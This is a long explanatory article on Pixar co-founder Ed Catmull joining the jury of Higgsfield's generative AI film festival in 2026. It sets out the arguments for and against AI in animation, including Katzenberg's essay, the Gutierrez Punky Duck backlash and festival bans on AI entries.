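# Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull on a generative AI film jury, and the dispute in animation

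## What Catmull agreed to do and how people reacted

In August 2026, Ed Catmull, the computer scientist who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, joined the jury of the Higgsfield Global Film Festival, a contest for AI-generated short films with $1 million in prizes. Its organiser, Higgsfield, is a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to a platform for making pictures and video with generative AI. Generative AI is software that has learned from many examples and produces new images, video, sound or text on request. Many artists object to it, partly because of whose work it learned from and partly because they expect to lose jobs to it. Catmull's decision to judge films made with it renewed an argument that people in animation had been having for several years.

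Higgsfield announced the festival on 3 August. Two days later, the animation trade site Cartoon Brew published *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition*, a short report that drew on a LinkedIn post by Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's co-founder and chief executive. On 7 August Creative Bloq, a site for designers and artists, reported that the appointment had revived the debate over AI and animation, and quoted a Cartoon Brew reader who called it a "HUGE knife in the back". The contest opened on 10 August. A week later, Higgsfield announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

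### Catmull and Higgsfield

Catmull studied physics and computer science at the University of Utah and stayed for a doctorate in computer science. While there, in 1972, he made a digital model of his left hand that later appeared in the 1976 science-fiction film *Futureworld*. He then directed the Computer Graphics Laboratory at the New York Institute of Technology, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Edwin (Ed) Catmull*, before moving to Lucasfilm to run its computer division. Steve Jobs bought the division's graphics group in 1986 and turned it into Pixar. According to Cesium's *Ed Catmull*, a biography on the software company's site, Catmull was president of Pixar for 33 years and also president of Walt Disney Animation Studios for 13 of them. He retired from Disney in 2018, so he was not speaking for either studio in August 2026.

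He also holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He shared it with Pat Hanrahan, another early Pixar employee, which is why the headline on Fortune's *Pixar* page, dated 18 March 2020, refers to "winners". Higgsfield introduced Catmull on X as "the man who invented 3D graphics", but he was one of several people who invented it.

Higgsfield, a much younger company, was founded in 2023 and launched its product in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Higgsfield raises $80M on $1.3B valuation to scale AI video platform* (2026). It mostly offers other companies' AI systems through one interface, including Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance. Reuters (2026) described it in January as integrating outside models instead of competing with OpenAI and Google. Higgsfield seems to have at least one model of its own, since CNA's *Higgsfield's valuation soars fourfold to $5.4 billion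 in six months* lists an image generator, Soul 2.0, among its proprietary tools, though Creative Bloq wrote that it has none.

Higgsfield's annualised revenue, a projection of a year's sales from the current rate, rose from $200 million in January to $700 million in August, and the company reported more than 30 million users. Much of the demand comes from marketing, with film as the showpiece. In May, Higgsfield showed *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute AI-generated feature, and headlines claimed that the company had presented the world's first AI movie "at Cannes". *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) placed the screening at the Marché du Film, the trade market that runs alongside the Cannes festival. Creative Bloq called it a hired screening with no connection to the festival itself, which is compatible with Patton's account. When Creative Bloq reported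 Catmull's appointment, it cited the episode as an example of the company's reputation for specious marketing stunts.

### What the software does

The dispute centres on video models, which are generative AI systems that make moving pictures from a text description, an image or another video. The user's instruction, in words or reference pictures, is called the prompt.

To train such a model, its developers collect training data, which consists of a very large number of existing videos and images, many with written descriptions. Most current video models use a method called diffusion. The developers add random visual noise to an example, have the model estimate the noise, and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this a very large number of times. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time, using the prompt to guide each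 step, until it has produced a new clip.

Everything a model can do with fur, rain or a character's walk comes from its training data, and people made most of the pictures in that data. That is why artists who have never used the software can feel that they have a stake in it. A finished model does not assemble its clips from pieces of stored films, although models sometimes produce something very close to a particular training example.

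The computer animation Catmull spent his career on works differently. Artists build digital models of characters and sets, animators decide how the characters move, and a program calculates the resulting pictures. None of that needs training data. Someone making a film for the Higgsfield contest would instead write prompts in Cinema Studio, the company's film-making tool, look at the results, try again, and edit the best ones together. The rules also allowed entrants to use ordinary 3D and editing software, so a film could combine both processes.

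### The job itself

Catmull agreed to be a juror for one contest. Higgsfield's festival page lists him first of four jurors, ahead of the cinematographer Phedon Papamichael (*Ford v Ferrari*) and two directors of live-action films, Paul W.S. Anderson (*Resident Evil*) and Alex Proyas (*The Crow* and *I, Robot*). Catmull is the only one of the four known for animation. The contest was not specifically for animation. It accepted any genre and style, and an entry could look entirely like live action, which some people overlook when they talk about Catmull blessing "AI animation".

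Catmull had served on juries before. ACM SIGGRAPH, the professional body for computer graphics, lists "jury member" among the roles he has held at its conferences.

The official rules, which Higgsfield (2026) last updated on 16 September, set out what the jurors had to do. They received a shortlist, which Higgsfield's creative team compiled and to which the company could add up to fifty films that had done well with its users. They judged the films on four criteria:

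- directing and storytelling
- visual craft
- sound and editing
- originality and concept

The jurors chose the first, second and third places and ten honourable mentions from these films. Those thirteen prizes were worth $900,000 in all. Paying subscribers voted on the fourteenth, worth $100,000. The rules bar jurors and their families from entering, and require jurors to stand aside from any film with which they have a conflict of interest.

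The jury may not have chosen the winners independently. In the post that opened the contest, Higgsfield (2026) said its own creative team and the jury would pick them together. The official rules leave the choice to the jury and override anything in the marketing, so they are the better guide to what Catmull agreed to do. After moving the entry deadline back, Higgsfield scheduled the jury's review for the six days from 9 to 14 October and promised results at the end of the month. No announcement of the winners has turned up, so the public record does not show which films Catmull backed or whether the jury finished its work.

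No sign of a closer tie between Catmull and Higgsfield has turned up either. When Higgsfield (2026) announced its new funding on 17 August, it published a long list of investors that did not include Catmull, and introduced one new adviser, the model Natalia Vodianova. The nearest thing to a Disney connection in the announcement is a friendly quotation from Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive whose firm, Smash Capital, took part in the round.

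It is not known whether Higgsfield paid Catmull for judging. The contest rules don't cover it, and neither Cartoon Brew nor Creative Bloq mentioned a fee. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that he was unpaid, since companies write contest rules for entrants and have little reason to include a juror's pay.

No public statement from Catmull about his decision has surfaced. Every explanation in the coverage comes from Mashrabov, who wrote that Higgsfield had admired the way Pixar brought artists and engineers together, and that Catmull would help judge "the first generation of AI filmmakers". Catmull's earlier ties to AI give the decision some context, but admirers and critics who say why he made it are guessing.

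### How large the reaction was

The hostile reaction is real but thinly documented. Three publications reported a controversy, but the only hostile comments any of them located were in Cartoon Brew's comments section. Creative Bloq quoted one person, who had commented under Cartoon Brew's report. Cartoon Brew's weekly roundup, *Epic Spaceman Profile; Ed Catmull Joins AI Jury; Disney’s Q3 Profits*, mentions "sharp reactions" in the site's own comments. Later in August, the marketing site ContentGrip called Catmull's role contentious in *Higgsfield’s US$1M film festival turns creators into its next growth channel*, citing Creative Bloq.

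None of the three reported how many people commented or what their jobs were. "Knife in the back" suggests someone who thought Catmull was on their side. That could be a working animator, as plenty of them read Cartoon Brew, but it could just as easily be a disappointed Pixar fan.

The journalists were also sceptical. Cartoon Brew observed that recruiting Catmull let Higgsfield link its own product to Pixar's breakthrough, and questioned whether anyone outside the company would accept the comparison, or whether the consequences for artists would be as good this time. Creative Bloq's reporter thought the competition was mainly a promotion. Both writers cover the field, so their doubts probably deserve more weight than the quotation that made the headlines, though they are only two people.

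Many people also praised Catmull's involvement in replies to Mashrabov's posts on LinkedIn and X, calling it a landmark that proved AI animation was being taken seriously. Creative Bloq's reporter suspected that AI had written a lot of these comments, but this suspicion was untested, and people are not very good at spotting machine-written text. Either way, replies to a chief executive's own announcement are a poor sample of opinion.

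Fewer complaints came from people who like AI film-making but disliked the contest's terms. One of their objections was that entrants had to be subscribers. That changed within days, when rules that took effect on 10 August let anyone with a registered account enter without paying.

None of this coverage names an animator, union or studio that responded to Catmull's appointment. The Animation Guild, a union that represents many US animation workers, could still have commented to its members without any trade site reporting it. But if a prominent animator had publicly disagreed with Catmull, a reporter looking for reactions would surely have quoted that instead of an anonymous comment.

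Amazon's fund for creators working with generative AI drew a bigger reaction earlier in the year. In May, it angered enough people in animation that Jorge R. Gutierrez, the director of *The Book of Life*, publicly apologized for his part in it. Gizmodo reproduced his apology. No comparable reaction to Catmull is on record.

"Industry backlash" is therefore too strong for what happened in August, when some readers of a trade site were angry and two publications covered the appointment with suspicion. It fits the wider dispute much better. Patton wrote that month that studios and some creative workers were embracing AI while large parts of Hollywood rejected it on principle. By November the dispute had reached animation festivals. Gaur (2026), in *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*, asked programmers at the three festivals where they draw the line, as Manchester moved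 to ban entries made with generative AI. The wider dispute was not about Catmull, but his appointment came during it, in the same week that Disney, which had cut well over a thousand jobs that year, reported a strong quarter.

People in the wider dispute hold roughly three positions. Some think filmmakers should try the new tools and find out what they are good for. Connie He, a former Pixar story artist whom Creative Bloq interviewed earlier in the year, made a short with Google DeepMind in a style she believes would not have been possible without AI. Others refuse to use or endorse generative AI because they believe the models are built on artists' work without permission and intended to take their jobs. They think a famous name on the jury makes the use of that work and the threat to jobs easier to accept. A third group would allow AI a limited place on terms that artists have agreed to.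 This is close to the hope that Pixar producer Nicole Grindle described to Disney Examiner, that AI becomes an artistic tool and does not replace the human element.

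## The case for taking part: AI as the next tool for filmmakers

People who want filmmakers to take up generative AI usually begin with history. Sound and computer animation came from engineers and frightened people skilled in the old methods, but they let directors do things they couldn't do before. If generative AI is the next such tool, cheaper production should let more people make films, and experienced filmmakers should get involved early enough to influence what good work with it looks like.

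Catmull is an obvious person to put at the front of this argument, because he was on the winning side last time.

### Catmull's record

Meta's write-up of *Boz to the Future Episode 26*, a podcast conversation with Catmull, credits him with three techniques that almost every 3D film and game still uses. The Z-buffer lets a program work out which of several overlapping objects is nearest to the viewer, so that it draws a cup but not the part of the table behind it. Texture mapping wraps a flat picture, such as wood grain, around a digital object. Catmull-Clark subdivision surfaces turn a blocky model into a smooth one by repeatedly splitting its faces into smaller ones.

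Catmull made his digital hand in 1972, but computer animation did not produce a feature film until *Toy Story* in 1995. Anyone who had judged it by how it looked in its first ten years would have badly underestimated it. That is a decent reason to listen when Catmull takes an interest in another crude-looking technology, though many such technologies never improve.

He seems well aware of that. In the May 2026 conversation, he told Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that he expects about half of his new ideas to be wrong for the rest of his life. He thinks the useful skill is dropping the bad ones sooner. He was less enthusiastic about AI than his new admirers on LinkedIn might expect. He said there is an "exponential growth of hype" alongside the exponential change in the technology.

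Catmull came closest to stating a principle behind his choices in the same conversation. Meta summarized his view as saying that the divide between art and technology is a "false dichotomy". Looking back on his move from animation to physics and then to computer science, Catmull said he "didn't think they were incongruous", and he called it a "societal problem" that other people do. He built his teams at Pixar and Disney in line with this view, with artists and engineers in the same rooms.

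Few people in animation would disagree with this, so it gives the case only limited support. An animator can believe that art and technology belong together and still object to a particular technology because of whose pictures it was trained on. None of the remarks Meta quoted from Catmull are about training data or jobs.

### Catmull's earlier AI role

Catmull's involvement in AI was public twenty months before his jury seat disappointed some people in August 2026. On 18 December 2024, Oliver Cameron, who runs the AI company Odyssey, announced that Catmull had joined its board and was investing in it.

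Odyssey makes world models, which are AI systems that learn how a scene fits together and changes so that they can show what happens next when somebody moves or acts inside it. Cameron and Jeff Hawke, who both came from self-driving cars, founded the company in late 2023. *World Models for Film, Gaming, and Beyond* (Cameron, 2024), the post that welcomed Catmull, also introduced the company's first product, Explorer. Explorer takes about ten minutes to turn a single image into a three-dimensional place that looks like it.

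Explorer builds the place out of "gaussian splats", small, soft-edged blobs of colour positioned in 3D space. With enough of them, a computer can draw a convincing view from many angles. An artist can then open the result in ordinary 3D software such as Blender or Houdini and edit it by hand. Odyssey also tried Explorer's worlds at Garden Studios in London, on a virtual production stage, where a crew films against a digital background. Cameron, Odyssey's co-founder, wrote that they looked incredible.

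Entrants to the Higgsfield contest worked differently. A video model returns a finished clip, and a filmmaker who dislikes the camera angle usually has to prompt again. In Explorer, the scene stays fixed while the artist moves the camera. Cameron promoted this feature, promising a degree of control over motion that video models would struggle to match. The tool Catmull backed in 2024 was therefore closer to the computer animation he knew than to typing a prompt and choosing the best result. His investment is good evidence that he wants generative AI used in filmmaking, but much weaker evidence that he admires films made mostly by prompting.

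Explorer could still harm artists. Cameron's post described the tens of thousands of hours that artists spend building digital worlds by hand as a "bottleneck", but that work is an environment artist's job.

Odyssey has also moved away from film. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The investment firm Natural Capital led the round, and other investors included Amazon, the chipmaker AMD's venture arm and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The company now lists robotics, science, healthcare, education, gaming and defence, but not film, as fields its technology will transform.

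It is a little uncertain whether Catmull was still on Odyssey's board by then. Odyssey's recruitment page, *Build something magical with us*, lists him as a board member, but it lists only the older investors, so it probably predates the June round. The June announcement doesn't mention him, though no report has turned up that he has left.

### Katzenberg's essay

The fullest recent statement of the case came from Jeffrey Katzenberg, who led Disney's animation revival in the 1980s and 1990s, co-founded DreamWorks, and now invests in technology through a firm called WndrCo. On 23 September 2026, seven weeks after the news about Catmull, he posted an essay on X called "The World is Changing: AI For Creativity". It is 2,377 words long, according to Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026).

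Katzenberg begins with a visit from a technology founder who showed him an animated scene made with AI. Lang (2026) writes in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, for Cartoon Brew, that the scene reminded Katzenberg of first seeing *Luxo Jr.*, the 1986 Pixar short about two desk lamps that persuaded many people computer animation could have character. Another such video later prompted an artist he had long known to ask him if the profession was finished, and he told her "Certainly not".

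Katzenberg does not dismiss people who oppose AI. Knapp (2026), in *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*, quotes him describing artists who rebuild one second of film for the tenth time because the ninth wasn't quite right. He attributes their hostility to AI to love of the craft, but he thinks resistance is a losing strategy because "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance".

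His historical example is the arrival of recorded sound, which put cinema musicians out of work. The musicians had predicted this, and Katzenberg grants that "they were right" and that the jobs never came back. He also acknowledges the artists who were displaced when DreamWorks stopped making hand-drawn features. Against those losses he sets what sound made possible, including the movie musical, the modern score and sound design, and he concludes that the art form ended up far larger than the one it had disrupted. (Whether generative AI will follow the same course is a separate question, and a hard one.)

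He therefore advises artists to stop fighting over whether AI enters the industry and instead fight over the terms, above all consent before a developer uses their work, credit on what comes out, and pay. This is more useful advice than "embrace change" because a union or an agent can write each of those terms into a contract.

Katzenberg decided in 2026 that AI tools had become good enough to use, and by his account the quality of the pictures changed his mind. "Up until recently it was slop," he told TheWrap two days after the essay, adding that this had changed for him only in the previous couple of months. He had long believed the tools would matter. In 2023 he was already calling AI "a new paintbrush or a new camera", and in June 2025, according to Innovation Leader, he compared its arrival to that of computer animation, which he remembered as breathtaking to some people and very scary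 to others.

Lang fairly complains that Katzenberg's essay leaves the question of displaced jobs mostly unanswered. Katzenberg counts the people who lose work and the art forms that emerge, but he never quite connects the two, and a new field like sound design does little for a violinist who has no way into it.

He told TheWrap that lower costs would mean more films and therefore "more jobs", but jobs would increase only if the number of films rose faster than the number of people on each film fell. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* reported Katzenberg's own forecast in 2023 that a major animated film would soon need less than a tenth of the artists. At that rate, studios would have to make more than ten times as many films to employ the same number of artists.

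### The planned studio

Katzenberg told TheWrap that he would make feature films and television with AI and "the best talent", but hadn't decided whether to create an animation studio or a digital platform to do it. He wants to show what top professionals can do with AI first, then let the tools and methods spread to semi-professionals and later to the public.

He also used Pixar's history to explain why this might have to happen outside the existing studios. Pixar, he said, could never have been created inside Disney Animation, which fought it. Roy Disney, Walt's nephew, had asked him not to make *Toy Story*, but Michael Eisner, the chief executive, overruled the objection. The story is quite persuasive as an account of institutions, because established studios have reasons to protect the way they already work.

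TheWrap's interviewer pointed out that Katzenberg has made predictions about the future before. He championed 3D filmmaking, which never took over Hollywood as he hoped, and in 2020 he launched Quibi, a service for short videos on phones, with $1.75 billion in funding. It failed in about six months. This history is a reason to be careful with his forecasts about how many films and jobs will appear. It matters much less for the advice to negotiate, which would be sensible even if AI proved only moderately useful.

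### Cheaper tools and new filmmakers

One argument for AI tools is that they could give more people access to filmmaking. Animation and visual effects have been expensive, so mostly people with studio funding have been able to use them. If a monthly subscription can buy nearly the same images, someone with a good story but no connections can still make the film.

Some people in the film business also see benefits in AI. Dante DeSario, who runs a management firm for AI studios, told TheWrap that many filmmakers never get a chance to make a first film, let alone a second. He hopes lower costs will bring back what he called "singles and doubles", modest films that earn a modest return, in place of a few enormous bets. In TheWrap's *Collage Wants to Navigate New AI Studios Through the Hollywood System*, he also calls AI "the savior of our business", though he has a financial interest in the success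 of the studios he represents. The producer Brian Grazer now uses Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out story outlines in about a week, a job that once took up to a year, and then gives them to a human screenwriter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Hollywood leans into AI, the real battle is over likeness* (2026).

Higgsfield's earlier contest, with $500,000 in prizes, drew 8,752 films from 139 countries, according to company data reported in Advanced Television's *AI film contest data points to industry living alongside Hollywood* (2026). India sent 1,805 films and the United States 1,041. Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, took this as a sign that the next great blockbuster franchise "can come from anywhere on Earth", as quoted in BroadwayWorld's *AI Film Contest Data Points to Where the Future of Cinema* (2026).

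The figures show that many people outside Hollywood want to make films this way and can finish one. They don't show much about who previously couldn't make films, because nobody reported how many entrants already worked in film or advertising. The comparison between India and the United States is less striking than it looks, because India has more than four times as many people, so Americans entered at well over twice the rate. The same publicity claimed that entrants competed "at the highest level", which a count of entries can't establish.

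Cheap tools make it easier to produce a short, but they don't give people more time to watch shorts. If costs fall for everyone, a newcomer's main difficulty may shift from paying for a film to getting anyone to see it. This doesn't defeat the argument, since plenty of people would be glad to have made a film at all, but it is safer to claim that more people can tell stories than that more people can make a living from it.

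Access can also mean access to a look, which is what Connie He believes AI gave her short with Google DeepMind.

### Mashrabov's comparison with Pixar

Mashrabov gave his own version of the argument when he announced Catmull's appointment. In the LinkedIn post that Cartoon Brew quoted, he wrote that Pixar "brought artists and engineers together to build something neither could create alone" and that this idea had influenced how Higgsfield built its platform.

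The sentence describes Pixar accurately but fits Higgsfield less well. Pixar's engineers wrote software for films that their own colleagues were making, and an animator with a problem could walk down the corridor and complain. Higgsfield mostly sells access to video models that other companies built. A filmmaker who can't get Google's Veo to hold a character's expression is Higgsfield's customer rather than Google's, and has no engineer to work with in Mashrabov's sense. Higgsfield does employ a creative team, and its Cinema Studio may well have improved because of what that team wanted. But Catmull spent decades building a partnership within one company, which is different from selling subscriptions to filmmakers outside it.

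### Who decides what good looks like

A better reason for someone like Catmull to sit on such a jury is that, if people are going to make these films anyway, the choice of which ones deserve attention will otherwise be left to an algorithm or a marketing department. A juror who spent decades running a studio that put story first might reward a film for its story and pass over one that only looks polished. The festival's criteria leave some room for this because they include storytelling, and Higgsfield told entrants that follower counts would not affect the judging.

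Other senior figures take a similar view. Martin Scorsese has become an adviser to the AI firm Black Forest Labs. In August 2026 a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm for more than a decade, published a framework in favour of AI under human control. Rushfield (2026), himself a member, writes in *First Look* that the group includes Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. Ron Howard, Grazer's partner at Imagine Entertainment, is less sure that filmmakers will decide the limits on AI. He told the same Los Angeles audience as Grazer that viewers will set them, and he expects AI-generated work to become its own subgenre.

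The weak point is the claim that studios will adopt AI "whatever Catmull does". Amazon MGM, Lionsgate, Netflix and Disney have all invested heavily in AI, so one retired executive declining to take part would not stop it. But adoption is not inevitable. OpenAI began winding down its video work in 2026, including Sora, the model that had alarmed many in Hollywood, because it wanted to focus on other business. Companies choose where to invest, and they pay attention to whether respected people will associate themselves with the product.

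A jury can also set standards only for the quality of the films, such as how well they are directed. It has no say over how the developers obtained their training data or what the artists were paid, which are the terms Katzenberg tells artists to fight for. Kennedy's group is at least the kind of body that could address those terms.

### Advocates with money in AI

A sceptic will have noticed that a good many of these people stand to profit. The known interests are:

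- Catmull invested in Odyssey and joined its board. He has no known stake in Higgsfield.
- Katzenberg's firm WndrCo has backed Cartwheel, which develops AI tools for 3D character animation, and Writer, which sells generative AI to businesses. He is also planning the studio or platform, and has reportedly co-founded a video startup.
- Mashrabov runs Higgsfield.
- DeSario's firm represents AI studios and plans to invest in some of them.

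Studio bosses have a different sort of interest. On an earnings call, David Ellison of Skydance called AI potentially "the biggest creative unlock in modern history", according to GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become*. He also said that AI would never replace artists. Investors on such calls tend to like hearing about lower costs, and artists like hearing that they won't be replaced.

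Much of the case holds regardless of its advocates' financial interests. Anyone can check whether artists and engineers do better work together, or what a subscription costs, and neither depends on who owns shares in which company. People who oppose AI often have an interest too, because their work may disappear, and that doesn't make them wrong.

Other parts of the case rest on someone's word, so the speaker's financial interests matter. Katzenberg's judgement that AI animation stopped being slop in the middle of 2026 and his promise of more jobs both deserve less weight for this reason. Catmull's position is slightly different. His investment suggests that he means what he says about art and technology, and his warning about hype is more believable coming from an AI investor, since it does nothing for the value of his shares.

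Katzenberg's position is the most awkward, because he may end up bargaining with the people he is advising. Two weeks before the essay, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that he was starting a company with Bill Peebles, who had led Sora at OpenAI. It isn't clear whether the company is the same venture as the studio he described to TheWrap. It would try to win over filmmakers and train its own video models, so if artists do negotiate over consent and pay, they would be negotiating with companies like his.

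In October the startup was in talks with OpenAI about using Sora, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), which relayed a report from The Information. The deal would let Katzenberg's company customise a model that OpenAI had already trained, before his artists had negotiated anything. As far as the coverage shows, he hasn't said publicly what terms he would offer the people whose work went into the model.

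## The case for refusing: why some animators called it a betrayal

Some artists would reject any terms Katzenberg might offer because they want nothing to do with generative AI, and they think their colleagues should avoid it too. In June 2025, about 150 people protested against it at the Annecy festival in France, one of the biggest events in animation. Lauri Sanders, a Belgian director and storyboard artist, read out a statement by more than twenty unions and other groups, including The Animation Guild. "Generative AI is neither a tool, nor effective, nor cheap," the groups wrote in the text Animation Magazine (2025) published.

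The animators' complaints ranged from unemployment to deepfakes and water use. The main arguments are best considered separately, because an AI company could fully resolve one without resolving the others. For example, a developer that paid every artist whose pictures it used might still put those artists out of work.

### Consent and jobs

Some animators object that companies trained video models on pictures whose makers mostly never agreed to it. Their moral complaint doesn't depend on whether the law required that agreement. An animator spends years developing a way of drawing, then a company sells a product that can produce something similar on request, and the animator gets nothing. A filmmaker who uses the product hasn't personally taken anything, but the subscription money goes to a company that these animators believe has, so they see refusing to pay as the obvious response.

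The objection about jobs adds to this, because artists' old work helps build the product that may replace them. Hisko Hulsing, a Dutch director, used to storyboard advertisements one day a week to help pay for his personal films. He said in Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Protest Disrupts ‘Danse Macabre’ Premiere* that he has lost that job.

Hulsing uses AI himself, though, and his short film *Danse Macabre* complicates the case for refusing it entirely. His team combined hand-painted artwork and 3D animation with models they had trained on his own oil paintings. At the premiere at Annecy in June 2026, about 100 people walked out before the film began, by his account, and some of those who stayed booed. Many wore stickers against generative AI. Hulsing raised his middle finger in response.

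Hulsing had publicly explained his methods beforehand, so the protesters could have known whose paintings he had used. Anyone who objected only to unlicensed training should have been fairly comfortable with the film. This defence would be weaker if he had started from a model that a company had already trained on other people's pictures, as artists often do, but it is unclear from Cartoon Brew's account whether he did. Still, the protest makes more sense as a rejection of the technology itself, or of what it does to jobs. Marcel Jean, Annecy's artistic director, said he understood those worries but called the protest a "witch hunt" against an artist who had been open about his tools.

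### The making as the art

Many animators also object on artistic grounds. They think that the art happens during the drawing, so a tool that skips the drawing skips the art. Ugo Bienvenu, who drew his Oscar-nominated feature *Arco* by hand, compared using AI to sawing off a leg because you own a great crutch, according to Daily Sabah's *Oscar-nominated director calls AI a danger to human creativity* (2026). Guillermo del Toro, who directs live-action and stop-motion films, makes a related point about creative accidents in Lang's *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI* (2026).

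Both remarks rest on roughly the same idea. An animator drawing a walk by hand makes hundreds of small decisions. A few of the drawings come out wrong in an interesting way, and the animator notices and changes the character. Somebody who prompts for the walk instead gets all those decisions already made.

Steve Henderson, who directs the Manchester Animation Festival, goes further, arguing that AI output is not animation at all. In Skwigly's *A.I and Animation*, he proposes that animation creates motion, live action captures it and AI "calculates" it. The distinction doesn't quite work, since programs also calculate plenty of the motion in ordinary computer-animated films. Henderson himself raises difficult cases, such as a film that people animated by hand before AI supplied the final look.

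Jean distinguishes between uses of AI in film-making. He told Gaur that ordering a computer to adapt a story "in a Ghibli style" is not animation, but that experimental filmmakers were early users of computers and have been early users of AI too. His distinction seems right. The argument from craft is strong against typing a prompt and accepting the result, but much weaker against an artist who spends months forcing the software to do something particular. It is also a better reason to avoid using AI yourself than to object when someone else uses it.

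### Why a famous name matters

One argument for refusing is that Catmull did harm just by letting Higgsfield use his name, however fairly he judged the films, because a famous name can make a practice look acceptable. A studio executive or film student who isn't sure whether AI film-making is respectable will look at who else is involved, and each well-known person who joins makes it easier for the next to join. Cartoon Brew called him "an especially meaningful recruit" for that reason, and Creative Bloq wrote that he lent the contest gravitas.

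People who like the technology seem to agree that a respected name matters. The New Indian Express' *A filmmaking tool or an existential threat* quotes the director Steven Soderbergh, who had used Meta's AI tools in a documentary about John Lennon. He said at Cannes in May 2026 that nobody with "a certain amount of creative credibility" had yet fully committed to AI, and he thought someone should, to see how people reacted. AI companies also recruit as if names matter. GamesRadar+'s *IMAX is hosting a "one-day global storytelling event"* reports that the directors Gaspar Noé and Harmony Korine served on the jury of an earlier festival run by Runway, another AI video company.

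It is harder to tell whether any of this changes minds. The best evidence in Catmull's case is the praise under Mashrabov's posts. If people wrote that praise, rather than AI, it is the reaction the critics feared.

This argument also explains why someone might feel betrayed by Catmull and not merely disagree with him. Higgsfield advertised him as a five-time Oscar winner and the executive producer of *Toy Story*. Those credits carry weight because of films he made with hundreds of artists. An animator who worked on one, or who went into the business because of one, could feel that artists had helped earn Catmull's reputation and that he was lending it to a company whose product threatens them. Nobody would feel betrayed if the head of an AI company judged the same contest, because animators never thought that person was on their side. No report quotes anyone calling the other three jurors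 traitors, although animation sites had less reason to look for such comments.

That is a reconstruction, since the coverage quotes the reader's "knife in the back" comment without the reasons behind it. The comment is easy to understand as an expression of disappointment, but it is weak as an accusation, because there is no record of Catmull promising to oppose AI and his role at Odyssey was already public.

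### Jorge Gutierrez and *Punky Duck*

The word "betrayal" fits Jorge R. Gutierrez better, because he had publicly opposed AI. He created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix, and was known for standing up for artists. Between 2023 and 2025 he posted memes mocking AI, and in one he called it a "mutant AI cockroach", according to the Los Angeles Times.

On 27 May 2026, Amazon announced a fund to give creators money and professional AI tools. It had already approved three animated series, including Gutierrez's *Punky Duck*. At the launch, Gutierrez compared working with AI to having sex and then being handed the baby. He meant that it was fast, but the comparison also illustrated his critics' objection that he was skipping the work between conceiving a series and finishing it.

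The speed mattered to him. *The Book of Life* had taken more than a decade to get approved, while Amazon approved *Punky Duck* two months after his first pitch. He said he wanted "artists driving tech, and not the other way around", and promised to be as cautious and ethical as possible.

Fans were not persuaded. Futurism's *AI Filmmaker Compares His Tech to Something That Gets Worse* quotes one telling Gutierrez that it is "a betrayal" and that people won't trust him again even after the anger fades. Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a sellout, which he said he found really funny. In posts on 28 May, del Toro, who had produced *The Book of Life*, promoted other animated films as "made by humans for humans". He didn't name Gutierrez, but Kotaku (2026) took the posts as a response to him.

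The voice actor Billy West, known for *Futurama*, was more direct. He described AI as the work of millions of artists "thrown in a blender" and told Gutierrez that using it made him "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts", Futurism reported. But West also tried to win him back, calling him a good man, according to Afisha Daily's *Режиссер «Книги жизни» отказался от ИИ-мультсериала после критики*, and ending with "We need your true self!"

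Other people were abusive. On 28 May Gutierrez warned that he would report death threats and asked people to leave his wife and son alone. He later wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". Some users accused him of inventing the abuse. When Futurism published its first article, its reporter had seen many disappointed fans but no death threats. But a reporter reading public comments wouldn't see private messages or deleted comments. Gutierrez's account is the main evidence for the threats, and nothing in the coverage contradicts it.

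He withdrew on 29 May, two days after the announcement. He wrote that "actions speak louder than words" and apologised to the people he had upset. He said Amazon had told him to do whatever was best for his family.

Gutiérrez's reasons were mixed, so this was not clearly a victory for the argument against AI. In May he said he was "absolutely understanding" of the concern about using AI in animation. In July, in an interview quoted in Bleeding Cool's *Punky Duck Creator Jorge R. Gutiérrez Reflects on Amazon/AI Backlash*, he put more weight on the abuse and said he had been "taking my family to hell". He still thought his intentions were good, and he had found that people treated AI as a black-and-white issue with "no in between".

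Henderson, who strongly dislikes generative AI, called the threats inexcusable and asked how threatening an artist could protect artists. He also pointed out that nobody knew how Gutierrez meant to use AI in the series, and the row ended before anyone found out. Hiring a full crew and using AI for backgrounds would have been a very different project from prompting for entire scenes.

### Gutierrez and Catmull compared

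Gutierrez was a working director who could lose his series. He also had a Speedy Gonzales film in development at Warner Bros. and a personal following, and he would need artists willing to work with him in the future. This left him vulnerable to angry fans and colleagues, who did make his life much harder.

Catmull had already retired and had no show to cancel or crew to recruit, so he had little to lose from the same pressure. There is no sign that he apologised or that anyone threatened him.

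Having so little at stake can also count against Catmull. Gutierrez could at least argue that he was getting an original series made after years of studios saying no, whereas Catmull could have declined the jury seat and lost almost nothing. But Catmull was only going to judge some short films, while Gutierrez, after years of mocking the technology, was going to use it to make a series for one of the largest companies in the world.

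The comparison shows a weakness of refusal as a tactic. Public anger works best on people who care what artists think of them, and they are often the people already most sympathetic to artists. Gutierrez and Hulsing both felt that anger, but it is much less likely to trouble an executive at Amazon.

### Festivals that refuse AI films

A festival can refuse generative AI without singling anyone out if it writes a rule, as Manchester Animation Festival did on 13 November 2026. It calls itself the UK's largest animation festival, and its short film prize qualifies the winner for Oscar consideration. Its *Submission Terms & Conditions* for the 2026 edition accepted "all animation techniques", but from the 2027 call for entries, a film is ineligible if a generative model created or altered any part of the final moving image.

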